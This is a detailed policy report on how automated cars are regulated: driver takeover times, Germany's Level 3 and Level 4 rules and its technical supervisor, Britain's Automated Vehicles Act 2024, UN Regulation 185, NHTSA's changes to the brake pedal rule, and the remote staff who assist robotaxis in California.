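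The average takeover time varied a great deal with the situation. Holding a device added about 1.3 seconds, and drivers responded about a second faster the second time they faced a takeover. In a handful of studies, drivers took about 1.4 seconds longer to respond to a purely visual request than to one with sound or vibration. Zhang and colleagues recommend that drivers not use handheld devices if an urgent takeover is possible. The UN rule on screens addresses only part of this problem, because the car can switch off a film on its own display but can't stop the driver from holding a phone or newspaper.

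Drivers also took longer to take over when they had more time. The longest average, 19.8 seconds, came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. Drivers who are not under pressure check the mirrors and adjust their seat first, so a slow takeover can be a careful one. Some of the quick takeovers involved harsh braking or steering.

Eriksson and Stanton's *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017) examined this calmer kind of handover. In a simulator at 70 mph, 26 people either read a newspaper or monitored the system until it asked them to take over. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so, according to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Those who were reading took longer, and their times varied more. The researchers warned designers against relying on averages. They also warned against using the short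 notice periods of emergency experiments for routine handovers, because rushed drivers may swerve or brake hard.

The driver who took 25.7 seconds may have been able to respond sooner, since nothing forced anybody to hurry. But the spread in takeover times matters for a rule with a fixed limit. Suppose that takeover times have a median of 4 seconds and that their logarithms follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. About 3 percent of drivers would then need more than ten seconds, and their cars would begin an emergency stop. If the median rose to 6 seconds, about 15 percent would.

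Drivers who have taken the wheel also need more time to understand the situation and steer steadily. In a German simulator study, Vogelpohl and colleagues (2018) found that most of the heavily distracted drivers switched the automation off within about eight seconds but took 12 to 15 seconds to look at the mirror and the speedometer. In a British experiment by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to return to stable steering. After ten seconds, therefore, a driver may be in control of the car without knowing how fast it is going or what is behind it.

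Regulation 157 only partly addresses this gap. When a driver takes the wheel in response to a request, the system must confirm that the driver is attentive before it hands over control, mainly by checking where the driver is looking. But some drivers in Victor and colleagues' test-track experiment hit an obstacle they were looking at. A driver who takes over in five seconds may be less safe than one who does nothing and lets the car stop, because taking over ends the automated driving that was keeping the car safe.

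Laboratory tests probably overstate how well drivers respond to requests to take over. Nearly all the experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed took place in simulators, and the averages left out people who never responded. Eriksson and Stanton issued requests after 30 to 45 seconds of normal driving, whereas a driver on the road might go hours without one. According to Visual Expert, a consultant's website, De Winter, Stanton and Eisma argued in 2021 that the tests are too short for people to become bored, tired or complacent. Zhang and colleagues say their results cannot establish how much notice is safe. Earlier reviewers had considered less than seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver and ten seconds adequate, but ten seconds is best understood as a reasonable convention, much like the 30-minute rule for reactor operators.

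### The end of Level 3 for two carmakers

Mercedes-Benz was the first manufacturer to gain approval under Regulation 157. Its system initially drove at up to 60 km/h. Since 2025 German rules have let it drive at 95 km/h, but only in the right-hand motorway lane and behind another vehicle. BMW followed in 2024 with a system limited to 60 km/h. Both systems cost about €6,000 extra.

In early 2026 both companies dropped the feature from their new flagship models, at least for now. BMW said demand was too low to justify the cost, because the system needs expensive sensors and computers but works only in limited conditions. Both returned to Level 2 driver assistance, and Mercedes concentrated on a version that also works in city traffic. Drivers get cheaper automation that works on more roads, but they have to supervise it continuously.

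Some critics blame the law. A 2022 study for innocam.NRW, a mobility network in North Rhine-Westphalia, pointed out that the 2017 act had not fully released drivers from liability, had set no rules for testing the systems, and applied only in Germany, while carmakers sell worldwide. The act's national scope explains the early years better than the retreat of 2026, because by then Regulation 157 had been in force for five years. The United Nations lists 57 parties to it. Liability may still deter buyers, since a driver who is presumed to be at fault has less reason to pay €6,000 for a system that lets them look away from the road.

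There is almost no evidence from Germany on whether drivers take over safely. The manufacturers do not publish how many cars they sold with the system, and neither the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA), which approves vehicles, nor the Federal Statistical Office could tell parliament's researchers how many are on the road. Without that number, nobody outside the companies can calculate how often drivers miss a takeover request or a car has to stop by itself.

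### The technical supervisor

Germany's 2021 law allows vehicles to operate without a driver. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* states that the law aims to move driverless vehicles from testing into regular operation. These vehicles may drive only in defined areas that the authorities of the relevant federal state have approved. Within its area, the vehicle must do all the driving without a person intervening or watching it continuously.

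The act defines the technical supervisor as a natural person who can switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres. For example, a delivery van might block a street where a solid line forbids overtaking. The driverless vehicle cannot continue without breaking traffic law, so it enters what the act calls a minimal risk condition, a standstill in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on. It then proposes a manoeuvre, such as crossing the line to pass the van, and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. If the supervisor approves, the vehicle checks the manoeuvre again and carries it out only if it would endanger nobody.

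Both must therefore agree before the vehicle makes an exceptional manoeuvre, but either can keep it stationary. The supervisor never steers or brakes, so this is remote assistance. A separate 2025 ordinance covers remote driving.

| Situation | What the vehicle must do | What the supervisor can do |
|---|---|---|
| The only way forward breaks a traffic rule | Stop safely, propose a manoeuvre and send data | Approve the manoeuvre or leave the vehicle where it is |
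| An instructed manoeuvre would endanger people | Refuse it and remain in, or return to, a minimal risk condition | Choose another solution |
| A fault affects the driving, or the vehicle reaches the edge of its area | Reach a minimal risk condition | Contact the passengers and arrange help |
| The radio link fails or an intruder gains access | Reach a minimal risk condition | Little until the secure link returns |
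| The supervisor or a passenger switches off the automated driving | Reach a minimal risk condition | Deal with the stopped vehicle |

The vehicle has to reach a minimal risk condition unaided, so an accident analysis should not have to assume that the supervisor will react quickly. The supervisor gets a specific question about a stationary vehicle and has time to answer it. This avoids most of the vigilance problem, though not automation bias. A supervisor who has approved hundreds of sensible proposals may approve the next one without looking closely, and the vehicle's own check will not catch a mistake if the check uses the same faulty interpretation of the scene as the proposal.

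The design also assumes that the vehicle can detect when it needs help. In Tempe, Uber's software did not detect the problem until it was too late. A driverless vehicle that misjudged a pedestrian in the same way would not stop and request help, and a supervisor who was not watching could not correct it. The supervisor therefore adds little protection against errors that the vehicle does not detect, and the law deals with that danger through approval of the vehicle and its operating area.

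In March 2021, the Bundesrat, the upper house of parliament, asked for an explicit provision on signals and instructions from police officers in its opinion on the draft (Bundesrat's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, 2021). The act's list of required abilities doesn't mention them separately, so they fall under the vehicle's general duty to obey traffic law. A supervisor might help when, for example, an officer waves traffic through a red light, provided the vehicle recognises the officer.

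### Qualifications, workload and liability

A 2022 ordinance requires a supervisor to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree or a state-certified technician's diploma, and a driving licence for the type of vehicle. It also requires manufacturers to offer training, and the owner to maintain the vehicle regularly and check it every day before it sets off.

Companies told the research institute Fraunhofer IAO for a 2024 study that the qualifications required of supervisors and of the staff who do the daily checks were too high. They have a point about routine decisions, because judging whether a vehicle can safely cross a solid line takes driving experience more than engineering knowledge. Interpreting a fault in the brakes or sensors does require engineering knowledge, but an operator could give that task to a few specialists. American regulators have proposed lighter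 training for the operators of microreactors that need no human action, and the same reasoning could apply to a vehicle that must always be able to stop safely on its own. The argument for strict qualifications is stronger while the vehicles are new and nobody knows which faults will occur.

Neither the act nor the ordinance fixes how many vehicles one supervisor may look after. The right number depends on how often vehicles ask for help and how long each answer takes. Suppose that each vehicle asks once every four hours, at random, and that every request takes two minutes. The average wait before the supervisor can start on a request is then

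W = ρ × 2 / (2 × (1 − ρ)) minutes,

where ρ is the share of time the supervisor is busy. With 30 vehicles, the supervisor is busy a quarter of the time and the average wait is 20 seconds. With 60 vehicles it is one minute, and with 90 it is three minutes. Tripling the fleet makes the wait nine times as long.

Averages also hide the worst case. If a network failure stopped all 90 vehicles at once and each needed two minutes of attention, the last would wait about three hours. Passengers in a stationary vehicle are usually safe, but 90 vehicles blocking streets could hold up ambulances. A fixed ratio would be easy to inspect but would suit some fleets badly. A better rule would require each operator to show how long vehicles wait on a normal day and after a common failure, much as the NRC made NuScale test its crews with several reactors in trouble.

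The supervisor is better protected in civil law than the Level 3 driver. The law does not presume the supervisor to be at fault, so a victim who sues the supervisor must prove at least negligence. Most victims will not need to do so, because the owner is still liable without fault and must also insure the supervisor's liability. These rules make the supervisor less likely to become a moral crumple zone for compensation claims. The supervisor could still be prosecuted for negligence, and an approval recorded under the supervisor's name would be obvious evidence.

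### Deployment and the dispute over the rules

In April 2026, nearly five years after the 2021 law took effect, the KBA told parliament's researchers that no vehicle in Germany had an operating permit at Level 4. The KBA had approved about 250 vehicles for testing Level 3 or Level 4 functions, and about 15 trials with buses and shuttles were running in German towns. One project in Friedrichshafen and Mannheim, with shuttles capable of running without a driver, had just ended after 58 months. Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz hoped to start robotaxi services for business customers in 2026.

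Industry groups mostly ask for common international rules. The digital association Bitkom and the supplier Continental want the EU to lift its limit on type approvals for driverless vehicles, which allows small series of up to 1,500 vehicles a year. The European Commission defended the limit in 2022 as a way to gain experience while the technology was immature. The limit could hardly hold back Germany, which has no approved vehicles, but it may discourage companies from investing in a model they cannot sell in large numbers. A UN regulation adopted in 2026 may meet part of the demand for common rules.

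Other complaints concern the German system itself. The federal states approve the operating areas, and companies told Fraunhofer IAO that they feared a different procedure in each state. The transport ministry published assessment guidance in 2024 to make the states' decisions more uniform. Continental considers the monitoring duties too extensive for large fleets. The association of public transport companies, VDV, thinks the law already allows regular driverless operation, but it wants clearer rules on who is responsible when several companies run a service together. It also objects that a software update meant only to improve comfort can lead to a new assessment of the whole system.

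VDV's request is reasonable if somebody can reliably tell a comfort update from one that affects safety. That is not always easy. Boeing, for example, extended MCAS to lower speeds without fully reassessing the consequences. The companies also have an interest in lighter duties, and the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages note that the published studies rely partly on the companies' own opinions. The act required the transport ministry to evaluate the rules after 2023, but no vehicles were in regular service, so the ministry could only study trials. Many of those still had a safety driver on board who could step in before the technical supervisor was needed.

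## Cars approved to drive without a driver: Britain, the United Nations and the United States

German law still treats a person who switches on a Level 3 system as the driver and presumes them to be at fault after an accident. Britain has passed an act that frees such a person from most criminal liability for the driving and makes a company responsible for how the car drives. New United Nations rules describe the evidence a manufacturer must produce before such a car goes on the road. The United States has so far worked mainly on the narrower question of what controls a car needs if nobody will ever drive it.

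### The Law Commissions' reasoning

The British act grew out of a January 2022 joint report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that advise on law reform. The commissions accepted that people find it harder to watch a car drive than to drive it, so they wanted the law to distinguish clearly between driver assistance, where the driver stays fully responsible, and self-driving, where nobody has to watch the road.

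A self-driving car could still ask a person to take over, but the commissions held that its safety must not depend on somebody noticing a problem without being asked. German law, by contrast, expects the driver to react to obvious circumstances even without a request. The British approach is easier for a driver to follow but demands more of the manufacturer, whose car must cope with a burst tyre at least until somebody has taken over.

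The commissions also wanted regulators, rather than criminal courts, to deal with most driving errors by software. A fine may make a human driver more careful, but if software runs a red light, every car with the same software may do it again, so somebody has to find and correct the cause. The commissions modelled their approach on aviation's practice of investigating accidents without assigning blame, and kept criminal penalties mainly for companies that mislead the regulator.

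Parliament adopted most of this in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Under the Act, a car travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". Uber's test car in Tempe would not have qualified, because it relied on the operator to watch the road. Any Tesla whose driver has to supervise it would not qualify either.

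### The company that answers for the driving

The transport secretary may authorise a car that can drive itself safely and legally in stated places and conditions. Every authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, probably its manufacturer or the developer of its software, which is listed in a public register. This company must have a good reputation and sound finances, and it is responsible for ensuring that the car continues to pass this test while it is authorised.

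Ministers must judge safety by a statement of principles that Parliament approves. The principles must be designed to make automated cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer overall. This standard is higher than the average driver's, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. The Law Commissions had set out several possible standards and left the choice to politicians.

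The car commits a traffic infraction if it does something that would be an offence by a human driver, regardless of what the driver's state of mind would have been. A single infraction lets the minister suspend or withdraw the authorisation, even if the company objects. Suspension could take every car of that type out of automated use, so for small infractions the minister will more likely use the Act's milder sanctions: an order to correct the problem, an order to compensate other road users, and a financial penalty, whose upper limit may depend on the company's turnover.

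A company commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds safety information it is required to provide, unless it took all reasonable precautions. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a higher risk of a certain kind of incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. The government may require the company to nominate an individual responsible for the information. That individual is guilty along with the company unless they can prove they took proper care. Senior managers are guilty if they consented to the offence or connived in it.

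The rule on managers targets people who had control, but the nominated individual could be blamed without having had it, and so become a moral crumple zone. For example, a company could nominate a mid-level engineer who signs documents that other departments wrote. The Act requires the individual's consent, but this is weak protection because an employee may find it hard to refuse an employer.

### The person in the driver's seat

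Some authorised cars will need a person on board who can take over. The Act calls this person the user-in-charge while the automated feature is engaged and they are in a position to control the car but aren't doing so. Users-in-charge cannot commit an offence through the way the car drives itself. They remain the driver for other legal purposes, so they must still hold a licence and stay sober. They lose the immunity if they deliberately tamper with the car so that it drives itself outside its authorised conditions, and the immunity never covers unpaid tolls or a badly parked car that they have chosen to leave.

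The Act's most important limit is on takeover requests, which it calls transition demands. The car must give the person a set time to take control, called the transition period, and must keep driving safely and legally during it. People with disabilities who may lawfully drive must be able to perceive the request, so a chime alone would not be enough for a deaf driver. The Act requires only that the period be long enough for the person to prepare and take control, and gives no number of seconds. When the period ends, the car must alert the person again and deal safely with a lack of response.

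The immunity ends with the transition period, but it comes back if the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with the unanswered request. If a person does take over and a danger created by the car's earlier driving causes an offence moments later, they are not guilty as long as they drove as well as a careful and competent driver could in those circumstances.

### An unanswered request, second by second

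Suppose a car is driving itself on a motorway at 70 mph, or 31.3 metres per second, while the user-in-charge watches a film. The car detects a lane closure 500 metres ahead and issues a takeover request. Assume a transition period of ten seconds, the minimum wait in UN Regulation 157. The car covers 313 metres in that time. It then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, which takes another

31.3² / (2 × 4) ≈ 122 metres,

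and stops 17.8 seconds after the request, about 65 metres short of the closure. At 25 seconds a van runs into the back of it, and the van's driver dies.

| Time after the request | What the car does | The user-in-charge | The authorised company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | Drives itself | Immune for the way the car drives | Answers for the driving |
| 0 to 10 seconds | Warns the person and keeps driving | Still immune, even while ignoring the warnings | Answers for the driving and for a warning that people can perceive |
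| 10 to 17.8 seconds | Signals that the period is over and brakes | Open to prosecution as the driver, unless the car fails to handle the situation safely | Answers for any such failure and for traffic infractions |
| 17.8 to 25 seconds | Stands in the lane with its hazard lights on | As in the previous row | As in the previous row, including for where the car stopped |

The collision falls in the last row, so prosecutors could charge the user-in-charge, perhaps with causing death by careless driving, but they would still have to prove the offence. The Act treats the user-in-charge as the driver but does not attribute the car's own actions to that person. The prosecution would rely on the ten seconds of ignored warnings, while the defence would argue that the automated system controlled where the car stopped and that the van's driver should have seen the hazard lights. If the terms of the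 authorisation required the car to use an empty hard shoulder, stopping in the lane would be the car's failure, and the user-in-charge would probably be immune again.

Suppose the car detects the closure at only 406 metres and otherwise does the same. It hits the barrier at about 34 mph, 14 seconds after the request. Since the full sequence takes 435 metres, the car should have slowed down while it was waiting. The company would probably have to answer for the crash even though the person had ignored every warning.

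Compensation depends much less on the exact second. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* explains that, under an earlier act of 2018, insurers pay the victims of accidents that automated vehicles cause and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. In the first version of the example, the van driver's own carelessness could reduce what his family receives.

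A fixed end to the immunity is easy to apply, but a person understands the road no better just after ten seconds than just before. In simulators, heavily distracted drivers often needed more than ten seconds to check the mirror and the speedometer. Users-in-charge who claim the immunity must either show that the period had not ended or produce evidence that the car failed to cope safely. If they produce such evidence, prosecutors must disprove the failure beyond reasonable doubt. Proof is also a problem because in most cases the evidence will come from the car's records, and the company that controls those records will escape sanctions if the user-in-charge is to blame.

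### Journeys with nobody in charge

A car can also travel without a user-in-charge, either empty or carrying passengers. A licensed operator must then have general responsibility for detecting problems and responding to them. The authorised company cannot be sanctioned for a traffic infraction caused by the operator alone, but it can be if the software contributed. Anybody who uses a vehicle on the road with neither a driver nor licensed oversight can be imprisoned for up to two years, or for life if the vehicle kills somebody.

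The operator will presumably employ remote staff, but the Act leaves their number, training and equipment to later regulations. A safety argument cannot depend on remote staff watching the road and intervening at once, because a car that needed this would not be travelling autonomously and could not be authorised for that use. British law therefore excludes the job that Uber gave its operator in Tempe, even if the person does it from an office.

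Police officers may signal directly to a car that is driving itself, and the car must obey as a driver would. If the car has a user-in-charge, it may instead issue a takeover request and pass the instruction on to that person. The German act has no separate provision for this.

### What Britain has brought into force

Most of this system was not yet in force in 2026. The official text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* marked all of Part 1, which covers authorisation and operator licences, as "prospective". Two smaller changes took effect on 1 January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. They extended the offences of tampering with a vehicle and fitting dangerous parts to cover software.

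The permit scheme for driverless taxis and buses followed on 15 May, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (July 2026). A week later the government invited companies to apply to run pilot services, and it expected the first passengers before the end of the year. It also consulted on the draft safety principles until 9 September. Ministers can't authorise any car until Parliament approves those principles, and without an authorised car nobody can be a user-in-charge or claim the immunity. Carrilho, writing for the website Net Zero Compare, says the government aims to implement the regime fully in 2027.

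The ban on misleading marketing takes effect on 7 January 2027. From then on, according to Simmons & Simmons, companies may use terms such as "self-driving", "driverless" and "autonomous driving" in marketing to British users only for cars that the government has listed or authorised as able to drive themselves. They may still describe a single feature as "autonomous emergency braking". A separate offence covers any business communication likely to make people think that an unauthorised car can safely drive itself, even if the wording avoids the protected terms.

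Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" would probably break the first rule, because adding "Supervised" does not remove the protected term. "Autopilot" is not on the list, so prosecutors would have to show that it was likely to mislead. California regulators needed more than three years to stop Tesla using "Autopilot" in its marketing there. A list of forbidden words is much quicker to enforce, though companies may respond by inventing terms that are not on it.

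### What the UN rules ask a manufacturer to prove

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two largely similar sets of rules for automated driving systems. Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and normally accept one another's approvals, including Britain, Japan and the members of the European Union. A global technical regulation is for countries under a different treaty, including the United States, Canada and China.

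Regulation 185 is not yet in force. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of the draft, which started a six-month period for objections. Unless more than one-fifth of the members object by the end of January 2027, the regulation will be adopted and take effect on the same day. That many objections seem unlikely, because the largest car markets supported the regulation. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month of the vote, which does not fit the six-month objection period.

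Older vehicle regulations mostly set a test and a passing result. The new rules depend less on such tests, according to a meeting report in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects UN working papers. The manufacturer must provide four main kinds of evidence.

A safety management system, which auditors check, sets out how the manufacturer finds hazards, decides who deals with them and controls software changes throughout the driving system's life. In the safety case, the manufacturer argues that the driving system is safe enough for its stated use. Tests in simulation, on a track and on public roads support the argument, and the manufacturer must show that its simulations are credible. After approval, it must monitor the cars in service and report how they perform. Each car must also record safety-relevant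 data.

A safety case might have exposed the fault that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. The manufacturer would claim that its car avoids pedestrians on the roads where it operates, and would need evidence that the car detects people away from crosswalks, predicts their movement even if it cannot reliably classify them, and brakes in time. Uber could not have supplied good evidence for the prediction step. A careful reviewer would have found the gap, but only by asking about people who cross in the middle of a road.

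Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the rules set no single pass mark for performance. That is reasonable for systems that drive in very different places, since a test for a motorway lorry would be little use for judging a city taxi. It also means two national authorities could reach different decisions on the same safety case.

Monitoring needs measures that reveal danger before many people have died. The European Commission presented one attempt to find such measures to the UN working group in October 2026, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. Researchers tested possible warning signs on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from an American study of human drivers. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, which means it would rank a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88 percent of the time,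 compared with 50 percent by chance. That is useful, but automated cars may crash for reasons other than following too closely, as happened in Tempe.

### Fallback users and remote staff

The UN rules also cover a fallback user, a person in the car who may have to take over. Before the system hands over control, it must check whether this person is "suitably engaged", based partly on where they are looking and whether they are touching the steering wheel. If nobody takes over, the car should reach what the UN now calls a mitigated risk condition, its version of the minimal risk condition.

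Within months of the vote, in September and October, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, submitted a series of amendments to this part of the text. They argued that it does not clearly define when a handover begins, and that manufacturers could misread it as requiring the car to start one whenever the user asks. They want the system to reduce its steering and braking gradually while the person takes over, and to take back control if the car becomes unsafe. If the person is still not suitably engaged when the time runs out, the car would have to abandon the handover and bring itself to safety.

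They also want the person to respond appropriately before the system disengages. This is probably their most valuable change, because looking at the road does not prove that somebody has understood it, as Victor and colleagues' test-track experiment showed.

The text covers remote staff in less detail. It refers to remote activities 19 times but defines only remote termination (disabling the automated system from a distance), according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. The drafters could not agree on definitions of "remote intervention" and "remote interaction". A later proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would explain both terms as help with a decision while the car continues to do all the driving.

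In October Britain suggested four categories: remote termination, fleet management, remote assistance and remote driving. It also raised the possibility of new requirements for how a car must behave when expected remote help does not arrive. German law already requires the vehicle to reach a minimal risk condition if the radio link fails. An international rule of this kind would improve safety more than agreement on terms, because a network failure can cut off a whole fleet at once.

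### Software as the driver in American law

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no federal authority approves a model before sale. The vehicles must meet federal safety standards, many of which assume a driver. In February 2016 the federal regulator, NHTSA, answered a request from Google, which was developing a car with no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA wrote that it would treat the self-driving system as the driver under those standards if no occupant could drive the car.

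The letter solved only part of Google's problem. Software could count as the "driver" who receives information from the car, but it could not satisfy the brake standard's requirement for a control operated by foot. NHTSA replied that it could not remove such wording by interpretation and would have to change the standard or grant an exemption. An exemption normally covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. Transport Topics (2026) reported that General Motors abandoned its Origin, a vehicle without some manual controls, in 2024, partly because of regulatory uncertainty.

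In June 2026, ten years after the letter, NHTSA proposed to drop the brake pedal requirement. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* limits the change to vehicles that no human is ever meant to drive. Cars with manual controls would still need the pedal. Earlier proposals would adapt the standards on gear shifting, windscreen wiping and defrosting, and tyre labels.

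The required stopping distances would stay the same. According to The Brake Report (2026), somebody presses the pedal with 65 to 500 newtons of force in the current test, and for cars without a pedal the manufacturer would specify the braking command instead. The comment period closed on 26 August. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the existing requirements apply until a final rule takes effect. In a television interview in July, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, questioned whether driverless cars need any manual controls, as Popa reported, but it was unclear whether the agency would change its rules on steering wheels.

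NHTSA's letter interpreted equipment standards and did not decide who is liable for the driving. Traffic law and most liability law belong to the states. Florida, for example, treats the engaged system as the vehicle's operator, while Texas treats the system's owner as the operator for traffic offences. The Texas rule is more useful to a police officer because an owner can be fined. No federal law creates an equivalent of Britain's authorised company.

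The new UN rules will not automatically fill the gap. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country under the treaty is expected to begin incorporating all or part of the regulation, but it may report that it cannot. American law requires safety standards to be objective, which in practice means that anyone can repeat the test and get the same result. A safety case depends on a reviewer's judgment, so NHTSA could not easily make it a binding standard. The agency is instead developing its own performance requirements, and in July it opened a year-long consultation on voluntary guidance that might cover safety cases and remote assistance.

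### Companies' own evidence

Under all three regimes, the company that wants to sell the car also produces most of the evidence that it is safe. That evidence can leave out something important, as Boeing's did when its simulator tests of its assumptions about pilots omitted the alarms that a real fault would set off. A safety case can contain the same kind of omission among hundreds of pages of sound analysis. Siddartha Khastgir, a researcher who contributed to the UN rules, defends the approach in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), calling the safety case and continuous learning from deployed cars key features of the regulation.

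He has a good argument, because regulators could not replace company evidence with a test of their own. British roads see roughly one death for every 200 million vehicle miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that a car is no worse, a tester would need about

3 × 200 million = 600 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would take 12 years, and a major software update might make the earlier miles irrelevant.

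The quality of the review therefore matters a great deal, and the UN text has weaknesses here. Britain found requirements in the text without matching assessment instructions, and vice versa. Japan raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perceiving the road to choosing the manoeuvre. Reviewers can see little of how such a model reaches its decisions, and investigators may be unable to find the cause of a crash. Britain has also warned that if a supplier and a carmaker split the approval, one might withhold information from the other, and it could become unclear which is responsible.

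Britain's criminal penalties give companies a strong reason to disclose what they know, but do nothing about hazards that nobody at the company has thought of. In the United States, NHTSA can order a recall after a defect appears. It has also withdrawn AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for reviewing automated vehicles (law firm Crowell & Moring, *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Federal oversight will therefore mostly come after the cars are on the road.

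### How careful is a careful driver?

The "careful and competent" standard is hard to apply. Britain's official road guide, the Highway Code, gives a stopping distance of 23 metres at 30 mph, including 9 metres travelled in the roughly two-thirds of a second before the driver brakes. If a child steps out 28 metres ahead, a driver who reacts that fast stops with 5 metres to spare. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds, which is common when a hazard is unexpected, covers 20 metres before braking and hits the child at about 20 mph. Both drivers might be careful and competent, yet an automated car that hit the child at 10 mph would have done worse than the first and better than the second.

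The UN's January draft set a similar standard. It required a system to be free from "unreasonable safety risk" and at least as good as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). Neither requirement makes clear whether a car may cause a crash that no sober human would if it also prevents ten ordinary ones. Britain's second aim, safer roads overall, suggests that it may, but the comparison with a careful driver suggests otherwise.

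Some vagueness is unavoidable, because no list of numbers could cover every street. But regulators could publish reaction times and braking rates for common hazards and require companies to explain any case where their car does worse. The British government's statement of safety principles would be a suitable place to specify which comparison counts.

### Losing the last manual control

Removing the pedal also removes a passenger's last direct means of stopping the car. The evidence on takeovers suggests that this matters less than it seems, because someone who has been reading for an hour is unlikely to prevent a crash two seconds away. In its November 2015 request to NHTSA, Google argued that manual controls could even be dangerous if passengers tried to override the system.

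A manual control is more useful after the car has stopped or when it behaves strangely at low speed. Firefighters may have to move a stranded car, and a passenger may want to get out of a car that keeps circling a car park. Neither needs a conventional brake pedal. An emergency stop button, a low-speed control for rescue workers and a reliable link to a remote operator could replace the conventional controls, and regulators should require such substitutes before they stop requiring the old ones.

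The order of the American changes is a more serious problem. As long as a manufacturer needs an exemption, NHTSA can examine the design and attach conditions. The agency expects that individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once it has updated the standards, and without them the conditions and the limit of 2,500 vehicles would also disappear. Yet NHTSA has not proposed any performance standard for the software. The revised brake standard would ensure that the car can stop when commanded, but in Tempe the brakes worked and the software failed to use them in time.

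## Remote staff behind California's robotaxis

Robotaxis carry passengers without a driver, but the companies that run them employ staff who help the cars from an office. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was making more than a million trips a month in California by September 2025, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The staff make decisions that affect safety, although the companies maintain that the cars can avoid collisions without their help. If the cars need more help than the staff can give, a fleet can block a city's streets.

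### Assistance and driving

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, also separates remote driving from remote assistance. It counts anyone who does even part of the driving in real time as a remote driver. A remote assistant only advises the car, but may give it a new goal or tell it to enter a minimal risk condition.

Motional's robotaxis follow much the same steps that German law prescribes. When a car is blocked at a crowded pick-up point, it stops and proposes a plan. An agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around the blockage, and the car makes the final check. Waymo's agents also handle simpler requests, such as checking whether a car is empty or needs cleaning.

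Assistance of this kind should not be urgent. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that one of Aurora's driverless trucks should still be safe if nobody answers its request for help, for instance because it can pull off the freeway. His letter was one of seven that companies sent to Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating their remote staff.

The boundary between the two jobs is less clear in practice. Tesla states in its letter that its staff may drive a car remotely as a last resort. They may take direct control once the car has slowed to 2 mph or less, and then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo says it has no remote drivers, but it has built a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training. A regulator could reasonably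 call this driving too, since the agent chooses when the car moves and in which direction.

The safety engineer Phil Koopman thinks the companies draw the line between remote assistance and driving in the wrong place. He points out in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a car can be "in charge" of the driving while a person performs some of it. In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, he gives the example of an assistant who decides whether a traffic light is red or whether the car may pass a stopped school bus. Drivers make the same judgments, which matter as much as steering.

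*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes an NTSB investigation that found a Waymo had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. All seven companies had assured Markey that their cars would reject dangerous advice. A car can reject a path that would hit something it has detected, but it is much less able to reject a wrong answer to a question it could not resolve itself.

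### What the companies disclosed

On 4 February 2026 Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee that some of the company's remote staff worked in the Philippines. Senator Markey, a Democrat, called this "completely unacceptable", according to the newsletter Changing Lanes. Representative Buddy Carter, a Republican, asked the transport department to investigate (Office of Representative Buddy Carter, 2026).

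Two weeks later, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) stated that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. About half of its agents work in the Philippines. Those agents need a Philippine driving licence, good English and a clean driving record. A more senior team in the United States deals with crashes and talks to the police, and only that team could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

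| Company | Where remote staff work | Typical one-way delay | Can staff drive the car? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | No |
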